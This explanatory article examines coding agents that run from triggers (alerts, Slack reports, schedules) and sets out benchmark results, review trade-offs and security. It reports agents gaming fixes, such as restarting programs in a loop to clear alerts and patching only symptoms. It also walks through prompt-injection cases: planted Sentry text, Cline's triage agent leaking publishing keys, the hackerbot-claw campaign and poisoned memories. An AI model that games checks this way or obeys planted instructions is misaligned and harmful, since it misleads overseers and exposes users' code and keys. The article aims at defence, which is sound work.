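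Automatic approval can also make it unclear who is responsible for a change. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a way for a team to share responsibility, which a tool can't bear. If one of the shop's automations writes a change under a service account and another approves it, neither step has a person's name on it. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers valued a clear statement of ownership more when AI had written the change. Some reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) ask the person who submits AI-written code to confirm that they understand it and will maintain it.

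Phamous and colleagues reply that mandatory review at Vercel was "already theater". Someone who approves a change after a glance learns almost nothing about it and can hardly answer for it later. Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 people at a large software company supports part of this. Since AI began to write code there, 47% of respondents said they more often review changes less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said they do so less often. One interviewee said that code authors in a hurry want approval rather than a review. In the survey, 62% also agreed that reviews now feel less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed.

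The reply is convincing for approvals that people give without reading the change, but less so for the larger group of approvals without comments, which Vercel also counts as reviews that produced nothing. A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read the change carefully, found no fault and learned something from it. Even a hasty approval puts a second person's name on the change, and if that change goes wrong, that person has a reason to read the next one more closely.

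Reviewer overload is also a reason to make review easier. When Newman and colleagues asked which measures other than AI review had helped most, respondents most often chose having authors check their own work first and giving reviewers more context about the purpose of a change. Respondents who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't use it. Vercel did greatly reduce its reviewers' load, probably because its system removed changes from their queue instead of adding comments.

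A team can also pursue the other purposes of review separately. At Framer, a second person agrees to a change in a Slack conversation, and colleagues get notices of what has merged, though they learn less from a notice than from reading the code. A team could also name a person responsible for whatever an automation merges, which would give that person a good reason to read some of the approved changes every week.

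## Alerts, bug reports and scheduled chores

Cursor's review agents start when a developer proposes a change, which identifies the lines they need to read. Other automations start from an alert, a complaint in Slack or a schedule. Their agents have to find the relevant code themselves, and the problem may not be in the code. Some of these agents also write changes, which then have to be reviewed.

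### From an alert to a proposed fix

At 2:40 in the morning, a third of the payments at the online shop begin to fail. PagerDuty pages the engineer on call, and the same incident starts a coding agent. The shop loses sales every minute the failures continue. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of up to $100 million in lost revenue for one hour of downtime at Amazon during peak sales.

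According to Cursor's *PagerDuty incident investigation*, a template for this kind of automation, responders spend the first ten minutes of an incident gathering context. The agent should do that work before they arrive. It starts from the incident's title, service and times. It uses Datadog's MCP server to look for errors, logs and traces (records of how a request passed from one service to the next) from the same period. It also checks what changed just before the incident, such as a deployment, a jump in traffic or a failure in another service. Then it searches the code and the latest commits for a change that fits the symptoms. If several causes are plausible, it ranks them and explains the ranking.

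The agent does all this alone and reports in Slack. It opens a pull request only if it has a "safe, high-confidence fix", and otherwise suggests the smallest steps that would confirm the cause. Since the agent judges its own confidence, Cursor advises teams to have it comment when it is unsure instead of opening a pull request. The engineer on call decides whether to merge the fix.

Pertschuk and colleagues write that Cursor's own version "has significantly reduced our incident response time", but they give no number and don't define response time. If they mean the time until someone has a first theory of the cause, an agent that posts within minutes will almost certainly shorten it. The shop's customers care about the time until payments work again, which depends on whether the theory is right.

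### How often agents find the right cause

Researchers usually test this by breaking a demonstration system on purpose and asking an agent what is wrong. Most of these systems run on Kubernetes, which spreads the parts of an application across many machines and restarts any part that fails. *From Chaos to Confidence* (Arora and Bhavya, March 2025) reported that the AI models of the time resolved only 13.8% of more than 50 such failures.

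*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 90 failures in a live system. Each agent had to explain the cause and then repair the system. A language model graded the explanations with a checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in 72.6% of runs and also repaired the system in 60.7% of runs. Codex with GPT-5.4 found the cause in 70.0% and did both in 53.3%.

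Other tests use recordings of failures, so every agent gets the same evidence. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 recorded incidents, and the latest scores are in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 754 failures recorded in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train ticket service. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 90 cases from eight public collections and tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

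| Test | Failures | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Bhavya, March 2025 | More than 50 | Resolving the failure | 13.8% |
| Clark and colleagues, 2026 | 90, live | Explaining the cause | 38.1–72.6% |
| Clark and colleagues, 2026 | 90, live | Repairing the system | 40.4–78.5% |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM, May 2026 | 59, recorded | Naming every cause, with deductions for wrong extras | Best model 47% |
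| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | The same 59 | The same | Best model 56.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 754, recorded | Naming the faulty component and the type of fault | Best model 78% on the shop, 68% on the ticket service |
| Bi and colleagues, October 2026 | 90, recorded | Naming the faulty component first | 69–87% with Codex, depending on the model |

Agents have clearly improved since early 2025, although the tests differ too much to show by how much. The 87% comes from the most favorable conditions. Bi and colleagues told each agent when the failure occurred and which components it could choose from. They had also removed cases that had several faults or in which they found no evidence of the fault in the data. An agent got full credit for naming the right component even if it misunderstood what was wrong with it, as agents often do. In Wang and colleagues' shop, GPT-5 named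 the right component in 86% of cases but the right type of fault in only 69%. Artificial Analysis and IBM grade much more strictly, giving zero to an agent that misses one of several causes.

Real systems also have small disturbances unrelated to the incident. When Clark and colleagues added some, such as brief network delays, Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several runs, they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it didn't fit the anomaly they were pursuing. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, similarly finds AI superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from correlations.

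The agents did worst on failures unlike those in older tests. Codex explained and repaired 57.8% of the problems that Clark and colleagues had taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 15.4% of 13 new ones. In one of the new problems, a machine sometimes failed to read data from its disk. Claude Code and Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk. Cursor's template could make this mistake more likely, because it directs the agent to the code and the latest commits. The agent might write a sensible pull request that handles read errors better, and merging it would stop the alerts while the disk kept failing.

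A longer search doesn't reliably help. In the May results from Artificial Analysis and IBM, GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 steps and scored 30%. Bi and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised accuracy by only two to four percentage points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Switching from GPT-6 Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points. For an incident agent, using a stronger model is therefore better than increasing reasoning effort.

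An agent's freedom to choose what it reads also matters. In one case that Bi and colleagues describe, a faulty setting stopped all requests from reaching a shop's inventory service, so that service logged no errors. The errors appeared in the cart service, where the failure rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. Codex compared all the services before and during the failure, found that the cart's connections to the inventory service were being refused, and identified the inventory service as the source of the problem. A specialized agent with a fixed procedure never read the logs and identified the cart service instead. Cursor's template lists what to look for but lets the model choose the individual queries. A team that rewrites the template as a rigid checklist could lose that advantage.

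### What a wrong diagnosis costs during an incident

A wrong lead first harms the engineer, who wastes the most critical minutes of the incident on it. A confident message that arrives before the engineer has looked at anything may also discourage them from examining the data themselves.

In the runs without added disturbances, Claude Code repaired the system 84% of the time when its diagnosis was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. It could recover from a wrong diagnosis because it was allowed to change the live system, see that the failure persisted and try something else. An agent that follows Cursor's template instead proposes a code change, and someone has to merge and deploy it before anyone learns whether it works, so each wrong attempt takes much longer.

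People usually notice the mistake quickly because payments keep failing. A fix that removes only the symptom is harder to catch. Clark and colleagues point to an older benchmark in which an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

The engineer's best protection is to check the evidence before merging, and the template helps by requiring the agent to list what it found in Datadog. In Wang and colleagues' shop, GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of the failures correctly, but in almost half of those cases it hadn't collected all the evidence needed to confirm the cause. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when they studied 5,000 investigations by AI agents. One agent reached the faulty service but didn't check its measurements, then returned to the symptom and blamed the service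 affected by the fault. When the researchers added one safeguard that ties the agent's reasoning to evidence and another that verifies the diagnosis, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and test. A team could try something similar by having a second agent check the diagnosis before it reaches the engineer.

The cause may also be a setting that no commit mentions. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a late-evening message about roughly 44 tests that had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) that someone had turned on that morning. An agent that could read only logs and code might have missed it.

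### A bug report in Slack

A support worker at the shop posts that a customer paid with a gift card but got a confirmation email listing the full price as owed. The post starts an agent. In the version Pertschuk and colleagues describe, the agent checks whether someone has already reported the bug and creates an issue in Linear. It then looks for the cause in the code, attempts a fix and replies in the original thread.

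Cursor's published template, *Fix bugs reported in Slack*, doesn't include a duplicate check or create an issue, so teams that want a record outside Slack have to add those steps. Its instructions require the agent to read the whole thread, including screenshots and later replies, because the trigger passes along only the text of the first message. The agent should trace the bug to its cause instead of stopping where the symptom appears, change as little as possible, and open a pull request only if it has a working fix. If it can't fix the bug, it should explain in the thread what it found and why it stopped.

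The agent can also try out its fix in the browser on its virtual machine, in this case by placing a test order with a gift card and looking at the email.

Suppose the real cause is that the order system sends the email before deducting the gift card and passes the same wrong amount to the accounts. The agent could go wrong at every step.

| Step | Possible mistake | What it costs | How it comes to light |
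|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate check | The agent matches the report to an old bug about expired gift cards | Nobody investigates the new bug | The support worker objects, or more customers complain |
| New issue | The issue names the email system as the faulty part | The wrong team receives it and has to pass it on | An engineer on that team reads it |
| Search for the cause | The agent stops at the email's template | The fix and the reply repeat the error | Someone who knows the order system reads the explanation |
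| Attempted fix | The agent corrects the amount in the email only | A reviewer's time or, after a merge, wrong accounts | A careful review, or the accountants weeks later |
| Reply in the thread | The support worker tells the customer that the bug is gone | A second complaint | The customer receives a payment reminder |

A false match in the duplicate check may do the most damage, because the agent then never investigates the bug. Missing a real duplicate only creates an extra issue and perhaps a second pull request for the same bug. A team can reduce the harm from false matches by having the agent link the suspected duplicate and keep investigating.

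The partial fix is hard to catch because the email now shows the right amount, as a screenshot would confirm, and the tests pass. The reviewer has to ask where the wrong amount came from, which takes more knowledge of the system than reading the diff does. The template also tells the agent to save important lessons in its memories, which could then include the wrong explanation of the bug.

The Slack summary can also mislead people. It describes what the agent changed to fix the bug, but a support worker may not realize that the change is still only a proposal. Instructing the agent to add that a developer still has to approve the fix would prevent most of these misunderstandings. If the support worker has pasted in a customer's own words, that text may also contain instructions meant for the agent.

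### Scheduled jobs that report and scheduled jobs that write

An automation at Cursor posts a weekly digest in Slack. It covers major merged pull requests, bug fixes, security and library updates, and technical debt (shortcuts in the code that someone will have to clean up later). It doesn't change any code. A change's author will probably notice if the digest describes it wrongly, but readers are unlikely to notice if an important change is missing, because they read the digest instead of the full list of changes.

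Singh's assistant at Rippling, which gathers his notes and tasks every two hours, also only reports. Its worst likely mistake is to treat two different tasks as duplicates and drop one. Singh has a good chance of noticing the missing task because he wrote or received most of the material and sees a new overview several times a day. A manager who relied on the same kind of overview for a team of twenty would be less likely to notice.

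Singh also has automations that create Jira issues from Slack threads and summarize discussions in Confluence, a shared collection of documents. These don't change code either, but they write to records that other people rely on. If an automation wrongly writes that the team agreed to a 60-day refund period it had only discussed, a developer may build it months later. Singh and Rippling have since extended automations to incident triage, weekly status reports and handoff notes between on-call engineers. An omission from the handoff notes could matter the same night.

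The daily search for missing tests does change code. Every morning, an agent reads recently merged changes, finds code that needs tests, writes them in the style of the existing ones, runs them and opens a pull request. The main danger is that the agent assumes the current behavior is correct. If the shop's new refund code mistakenly leaves out the shipping fee, the agent may write a test that expects a refund without it. That test passes at first but fails when a developer later fixes the refund, which makes the fix look like a mistake.

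Pertschuk and colleagues write that this agent changes the product's behavior "when necessary". A reviewer who expects only tests could miss such a change, so it would be safer for the agent to report the problem and leave the product code alone. The test files may also get little human attention, since Cursor's approval agent can approve them without a human reviewer.

A team can limit an agent to reporting, and keep it from writing code, by choosing which tools it gets. Cursor's templates for a Slack digest and for answering product questions don't need a repository. The weekly digest of code changes needs one, so its creator should remove the default tool for opening pull requests.

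### A coordinator that remembers

Each of these automations handles one recurring task and keeps little besides its notes between runs. Projects, which Cursor released in beta in September, is meant for work that lasts months. According to Cursor's changelog, the developer talks to a coordinating agent, which plans the work, starts other agents to do it and brings back the results for the developer to check. Because the coordinating agent writes no code itself, it can respond to new instructions while the other agents are busy.

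All the agents in a project share a set of files, where they record research, plans, and what they learn about the code and the developer's preferences. If one agent works out how to test the shop's payment service, the others can follow its instructions. The coordinator can also subscribe to a Slack channel, a schedule or all of a developer's pull requests. If it subscribes to a bug-report channel, it delegates work each time a report comes in. A project that built the gift card feature may still have the reasons for its behavior on file, whereas a separate automation would have to work them out.

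The shared files can also spread mistakes. *Cursor Projects te promete flotas de agentes* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a critical post on a small Spanish blog, describes a hypothetical agent that passes its tests with a sloppy stand-in for a real service. Later agents pick up the method from the shared files, which nobody checks. The concern is reasonable, and a team could respond by reviewing changes to those files the way it reviews code.

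Robbins and Lindh describe how people at Cursor gradually hand over control. In a migration, such as replacing an old styling system across hundreds of pull requests, the developer reads every change closely at first and reviews less as the changes prove reliable. One engineer did the same with the company's design system (its standard buttons, menus and other components), at first reviewing every fix and correcting the bad ones. Now the coordinator scans each new pull request and moves suitable components into the design system. When the same mistake appears twice, it adds a lint rule, an automatic check that flags the mistake in future code.

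Cursor expects this project to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day, and the engineer "checks in where attention is needed". At five minutes each, reading them all would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and more than 8 hours, so on busy days the engineer can read only some of them and has to rely largely on the coordinator's reports to choose which. Developers would soon notice a bad lint rule, because it would interrupt them when their code is fine. But if two buttons that look alike but behave differently were merged, the mistake could go unnoticed until a user pressed the button and it did the wrong thing.

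Cursor doesn't report how many of the project's changes needed correction. GitHub has an agent that breaks large issues into smaller tasks, and the company's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) reports that 514 of the 761 resulting pull requests, about two-thirds, were merged. Design-system fixes are probably easier than many of those tasks, but if a third of 100 daily changes were unsuitable, someone would still have to catch 33 a day.

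### Thirty percent more and six times as many

Robbins and Lindh call Projects "a substantial productivity multiplier". They report that new users merge 30% more pull requests and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. Their announcement omits the number of users, the period measured, and whether the comparison was with other people or with the users' own earlier work. The figures appear in a passage about Cursor's own use of Projects, so they may describe only its staff.

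Even with those details, the sixfold figure wouldn't measure the effect of Projects, because people chose whether to use it. Suppose the shop has ten developers. Eight build new features and merge five pull requests a week each. The other two are replacing the old styling in hundreds of files and merge 30 small pull requests a week each, as they would have with any coding agent. Both choose Projects because Cursor recommends it for migrations. Projects users therefore merge six times as many pull requests each as their colleagues, even though Projects hasn't increased the number.

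The group of developers who mainly use Projects also leaves out anyone who tried it, found it unhelpful and went back to ordinary agents. Those who remain are people it worked for, or whose jobs suited it from the start.

The 30% figure is less distorted in this respect, because new users include some who will later give up. But developers are likely to try a tool for large projects when they are about to start one, and they might have merged more pull requests that month anyway. Projects may also split the same work into smaller pieces, which raises the number of pull requests.

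There may still be a real benefit, since an agent that works through a tedious migration overnight probably gets more of it done. Cursor could measure the effect by giving a random half of interested teams access a few months before the rest. It would then have to compare everyone who received access, including those who never opened Projects, with everyone still waiting. It would also have to count finished migrations and fixed bugs, as well as pull requests.

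## When outsiders' text reaches the agent

A customer tells the online shop's support team that a payment failed. A support worker pastes the message into Slack, which starts the coding agent that handles bug reports. The customer has no access to the shop's repository, but the agent reading the message has a full copy of it. If the message contains instructions meant for an AI model, the agent may follow them. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input to make it follow instructions its owner did not give.

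A language model receives the team's saved instructions, the customer's message and the code as one long text. AI companies train models to prioritize the owner's instructions, but the training doesn't always work, and a planted instruction can look like a normal part of the task.

Agents that people start by hand have the same weakness. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes a test by Tenet Security, an AI agent security company. Its researchers planted instructions in Sentry error reports, which outsiders can send because websites report errors from their visitors' browsers. They confirmed the weakness at more than 100 real targets, and their attack succeeded 85% of the time across the most popular agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack.

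In the scenario Tenet describes, a developer asks the agent to fix open errors. With Cursor's Sentry trigger, the error report starts the agent, so an outsider can choose when it runs as well as some of the text it reads. A developer watching the run might stop the agent if it contacted an unknown website, but nobody would be watching a run that started at three in the morning, and a cloud agent runs commands without asking for approval.

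### Three conditions for serious harm

Planted text does little damage unless the agent has access to data worth stealing or can change something. *Security Risks*, an online guide to AI coding tools, quotes Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and communication with the outside world. For coding agents, the third part should include any power to act, because an agent that can publish a release can do harm without leaking any data.

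Suppose the shop's agent reads customers' complaints but has no repository, keys or outside connections. If someone fools it, the worst result is a misleading summary in Slack. If the same agent also has the key to the payment service and can reach any website, a planted instruction could make it leak customers' data. The agent's job is to read complaints, so the shop can't remove the untrusted input and has to limit what the agent can access and do.

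Cursor's cloud agents have internet access unless the customer restricts it, and Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent upload code to a malicious website. An automation therefore meets all three conditions for such an attack if it has a repository, default network settings and a trigger that passes along customers' messages.

### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

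Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort new issues on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands. It could read the project's code but not change it, which may have made it look safe. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which had the keys for publishing new versions. Someone who controlled the agent could use that storage to reach the keys.

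Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line program, and left the exposed one active. Cline believed it had finished replacing the keys because a management page showed no active ones.

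On 17 February, an outsider used the remaining key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have received it, since automatic build systems also download packages. The post states that the attacker got the key by planting instructions in an issue title. Cline describes this route but doesn't say who took the key or when.

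Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the release contained no malicious code. But the outsider could have used the same key to publish something far worse. Cline writes that giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." It has since removed its AI issue sorting, separated the release process from the shared storage and stopped using long-lived npm keys. It also tests whether deleted keys have stopped working.

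### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In the two weeks before Cursor launched Automations, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked automatic workflows in public repositories. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, names seven targets and reports in one passage that the attacker ran its own code in at least four of them, and in another that it did so in at least six. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, confirmed the campaign. According to SC Media, the account claimed to have scanned about 47,000 repositories, so a small project could not count on going unnoticed.

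Most of the workflows that failed were ordinary scripts with no AI model. They started when an outsider opened a pull request or wrote a comment, and they ran what the outsider had submitted with the repository's permissions. The campaign is therefore better evidence about the risks of automatic triggers than about prompt injection.

Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, suffered the most damage. Sharma reports that the attacker stole a key with broad permissions. Someone used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and place a suspicious file in a marketplace for editor extensions. Aqua removed the vulnerable workflow and the file, revoked the key used to publish it, restored public access and republished the latest version.

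Datadog lost much less in a similar attack. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that the company's AI reviewer raised an alert about half a minute after the first malicious pull request. Eighteen minutes later the attacker opened another, and its code ran within 15 seconds, too soon for anyone to step in. The attacker only managed to add a harmless commit on a new branch, because Datadog's rules protected the main branch and the workflow had no critical secrets. Datadog fixed the workflow the same day.

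The account also tried prompt injection on two AI agents, Datadog's issue sorter and a code reviewer in a project called ambient-code. Both recognized and ignored the planted instructions. The reviewer's tools also didn't allow it to change files, and Datadog found that its sorter could not have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the repository even if it had followed the instructions.

These two agents and Cline's all used the same Anthropic tool for running Claude on GitHub. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used it. Cline's agent was more dangerous mainly because of what it could access.

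### How often planted instructions work

Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, the chance is 58.4% with only ten attempts. Anthropic has since replaced all three models, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. But a team that picks a small model to save money should check how well it resists injection before letting it read outsiders' text.

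If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 21.7% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would mean about a 1 in 400 chance for each. That risk would be small if developers decided when the agent ran, but with an event trigger, an outsider can keep trying by sending more messages or causing more errors. People would notice a hundred strange GitHub issues in a day, but they might miss a hundred strange error reports among thousands.

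Tenet's 85% is much higher, probably because its planted text resembled the error tracker's own repair advice, which an agent fixing an error has good reason to follow. Many of hackerbot-claw's messages openly told the agents to drop their instructions, which is easier to recognize. The reviewer at ambient-code also rejected a version disguised as ordinary project guidelines, so some disguises fail. Still, the refusals in the hackerbot-claw campaign are weak evidence that an agent would resist text written to fit its task.

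### Who can start a run

A team can avoid many of these attempts by restricting who can start the agent. Outsiders usually propose changes to a public project from a fork. Cursor doesn't start automations on these pull requests because running outside code with the repository's permissions isn't safe. The trigger for merged pull requests is an exception, since the code is in the repository by then. Someone should have approved it, but a reviewer looking for bugs may have missed a sentence aimed at an AI model. Cursor also suggests pushing the outsider's branch to the main repository as a workaround. A developer who does this should read the whole change first, because the fork rule no longer protects the team.

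The fork rule doesn't cover comments on issues, which can also start a run. Anyone can usually comment in a public repository, and Cursor's reference page lists no restriction on whose comments can start a run. A label trigger is safer, because GitHub normally lets only people with a role in the repository add labels. A team member can read the issue before adding the label that starts the agent.

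Cursor's Slack triggers work only in public channels, which are open to the company's whole workspace. Private conversations therefore can't start runs, but a team also can't restrict an automation to a private channel where only a few trusted people post. Even a trusted colleague can pass on an outsider's text without noticing anything wrong with it, as the payment complaint shows.

Webhooks require a key, and if a team has set up a list of allowed internet addresses, Cursor also rejects calls from any other address. The key keeps strangers from calling the webhook directly, but it doesn't filter the content of legitimate calls. If the shop's payment system forwards a customer's note, the agent will read it. When an automation uses a service account, anyone with the key can also retrieve the results of runs started with it, which is another reason to store it carefully.

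GitHub is stricter. Copilot automations work only in private and internal repositories, and each can act in only one repository. By default, they also ignore events from people without write access, although the creator can change this, according to GitHub. GitHub also removes hidden text from issues and comments before passing them to its cloud agent, but visible instructions still reach the agent.

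The limit to one repository matters because companies often keep public and private code under the same organization. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider could extract data from an organization's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. The flaw was in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a different product from Copilot automations. An agent with access only to the public repository could not have revealed the private code.

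Railway has the narrowest rule for pull requests. Only those that the user opens can start that user's automation, which excludes pull requests from other people, bots and forks. Railway's alert trigger is less strict, because an outsider might be able to cause an alert by overloading the site.

| Product | Pull requests that can start a run | How outsiders' text can still reach the agent |
|---|---|---|
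| Cursor Automations | Those from the repository's own branches; those from forks only after merging | Error reports, comments on public issues, messages that staff or programs forward |
| GitHub Copilot automations | Those from people with write access, unless the creator allows others | Text that someone with write access copies into an issue |
| Railway automations | The user's own | Visitors' text in the logs an agent reads after an alert |

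### Notes planted for later runs

An injection usually affects one run, but memories can make it last longer. Cursor warns that untrusted input may lead to "misleading or malicious memories" that affect later runs, but memories are on by default for every automation. Researchers have shown that this kind of attack works on other agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways that research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July.

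Suppose a message leads the shop's agent to save a note that complaints about a certain payment page are always false alarms. Weeks later, a customer reports a real theft through that page, and the agent dismisses the complaint. Nothing in the new message looks suspicious. The false information comes from the agent's notes, which it treats as its own experience. The team would have to read the memories to find the cause, then search old runs to learn where the note came from.

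Cursor keeps separate memories for each automation, so a false note from the bug-report agent doesn't reach the agent that approves pull requests. A team can also turn memories off, which is sensible for an automation that reads customers' messages unless its notes save a lot of work. If the team keeps memories on, someone should read them regularly and delete any whose origin nobody can explain.

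### Protections that work when the model is fooled

A team should assume that some planted instruction will eventually succeed and ask what would stop the agent then. Prompt rules, such as the approval template's instruction to distrust what a pull request's author writes, would not stop it. Other protections work regardless of what the model does, though most cover only part of the problem.

| Protection | Does it work if the model is fooled? | What it leaves open |
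|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore planted text | No | Everything the agent can reach |
| Review by another AI model | Only if that model isn't fooled too | Anything the run did before the review |
| Hiding secrets from the model | Partly | Commands on the machine can still use them |
| Human review before merging | Yes, for code changes the reviewer understands | Data that the agent has already sent out |
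| Limits on network access | Yes | The sites that remain reachable |
| Leaving out tools, keys and repositories | Yes | Misuse of whatever remains |

Cursor counts the draft pull request among its protections against prompt injection, and a careful reviewer may well reject a malicious change. But the agent may already have sent the shop's code to a stranger before the reviewer sees the draft. A person could stop this by reviewing each action before the agent takes it, and Railway asks a person to approve changes by default. But NVIDIA, whose security team tests AI systems by attacking them, warns that people who get many such requests start approving them without reading.

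NVIDIA considers limits on network access mandatory, because they can stop an agent from sending data to arbitrary sites even after an attack has succeeded. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex turns off internet access by default once a cloud agent starts work. GitHub also restricts its agent's access, but Cursor's customers have to choose a restriction themselves.

Cursor offers one mode that allows a default set of sites plus any the team adds, and a stricter one that allows only sites the team has listed. Even the stricter mode leaves Cursor's services and code hosts reachable. Both take some work, because an agent that can't reach a site it needs may fail to install a library or upload its screenshots. Only Enterprise administrators can lock the team's default, so individual users on other plans can override it. A team could set the limit on the automation's saved environment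 instead. That limit takes priority over a user's own setting unless an administrator has locked the team's policy.

If a team marks a key or password as a Runtime Secret, Cursor replaces it with a placeholder in the text the model reads, the transcript and the agent's commits. But the key stays on the machine for programs to use, so a command planted by an outsider might be able to use it too. Hiding keys is still worthwhile, because Cursor keeps transcripts indefinitely by default, and the attacker behind the malicious Claude Code extension found keys in old session records. That breach involved no prompt injection, and Cursor says it did not affect customers' cloud agents. For access to cloud services, Cursor recommends keys that expire quickly, which reduce the damage if one leaks.

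Cursor argues that an unattended agent in an isolated machine can be safer than an agent on a developer's laptop, which usually has full internet access and many more privileges. This is true if the team restricts the network and gives the agent few permissions. If the agent has the default internet access and a powerful key, isolation still protects other customers and the developer's laptop, but not the code and keys inside the isolated machine.

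The strongest protection is to severely limit what an agent that reads strangers' text can do. Hamsen and colleagues publish an example in which a model sorts pull requests by title. The model can read one file and write one word to another, and it has no access to the key that changes labels. A separate program checks that the word is one of three permitted categories before adding the label. The shop could handle complaints the same way. A model would only sort them, and a developer would read those marked as bugs before starting an agent that can see the code. This would delay some fixes until morning, but a customer who fooled the model could cause nothing worse than a wrong label.

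## What has been measured about output and review

Coding agents clearly lead developers to produce more code. It is harder to tell whether agents that start without a prompt lead to more useful software, because most of the evidence comes from agents that a person prompted. Cursor's figures combine prompted and unprompted agents.

### Cursor's own pull requests

In December 2025, cloud agents wrote about one in ten of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its main repository. Truell put the share at 35% in February 2026. *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, a post by Hogan and Saripalli that Agentpedia dates to 30 July, puts it at "more than half". *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud*, 0dev's repost of the company's announcement, gives the exact figure of 56%.

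Hogan and Saripalli attribute much of the rise to better virtual machines. Agents had struggled with the many commands needed to run Cursor's code, so the engineers wrote one program that starts all the services. Agents could then test a change from start to finish and record the result. For many tasks, engineers now merge the code without running it on their own computers. An automation called Cloud Doctor looks for faults in the virtual machines and can open pull requests to fix them.

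Cloud Doctor's repairs presumably count toward the 56%, but so does any change a developer requested by typing a prompt, so the share doesn't show how much work began without one. It also doesn't show whether Cursor produces more. If people wrote 90 of the pull requests merged each week in December and agents wrote 10, a 56% share in July could mean that the total is still 100 and agents write 56 of them, or that people still write 90 and agents write about 115. The share also leaves out the pull requests engineers rejected, the time they spent correcting the rest, and the size and value of what they merged. Although it is good evidence that Cursor's engineers rely on cloud agents, it is weak evidence of what the company gains from them.

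### Changes that nobody accepted by hand

Cursor's Developer Habits Report for spring 2026 lists "the shift to automation" as one of its five themes. According to the report, use of Automations grew quickly, but Cursor does not disclose the run counts, so readers can't tell whether the number of runs is large or small.

The report also tracks the share of AI-written changes that reach a commit without a developer separately accepting them. That share rose from 7% in January to about 36% in May. It had already reached 29% by 2 March, three days before Automations launched, so about three-quarters of the rise came before the launch. Automations is only one possible cause of the rest.

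A developer who lets an agent commit its changes can still read all of them later in the pull request, and so can a colleague. The developer has skipped one check, which matters most if the team also merges without review. The figure therefore doesn't support Gergely's interpretation in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that around 40% of developers "no longer personally check the code".

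In its more recent figures, Cursor reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January and that the median pull request has more than doubled in size. Cursor concludes that developers are shipping more, but an edit may never reach a customer, and a pull request twice as long takes longer to review carefully.

### One turn or twelve

Cursor has also published figures for June 2026 on cloud agents that people started themselves. The figures are grouped by the number of turns in a conversation, from a single request to a long exchange with corrections. Multiplying the two published rates gives the share of conversations that led to a merged pull request.

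| Length of conversation | Opened a pull request | Share of those that merged | Conversations with a merged pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | About a third | 67% | About 22% |
| 12 or more turns | More than four in five | 59% | At least 47% |

An automation's run resembles a one-turn conversation, because the agent receives its instructions and works to the end without anyone pointing out what it missed. If follow-up messages are why the result rises from 22% to 47%, automations don't get that benefit.

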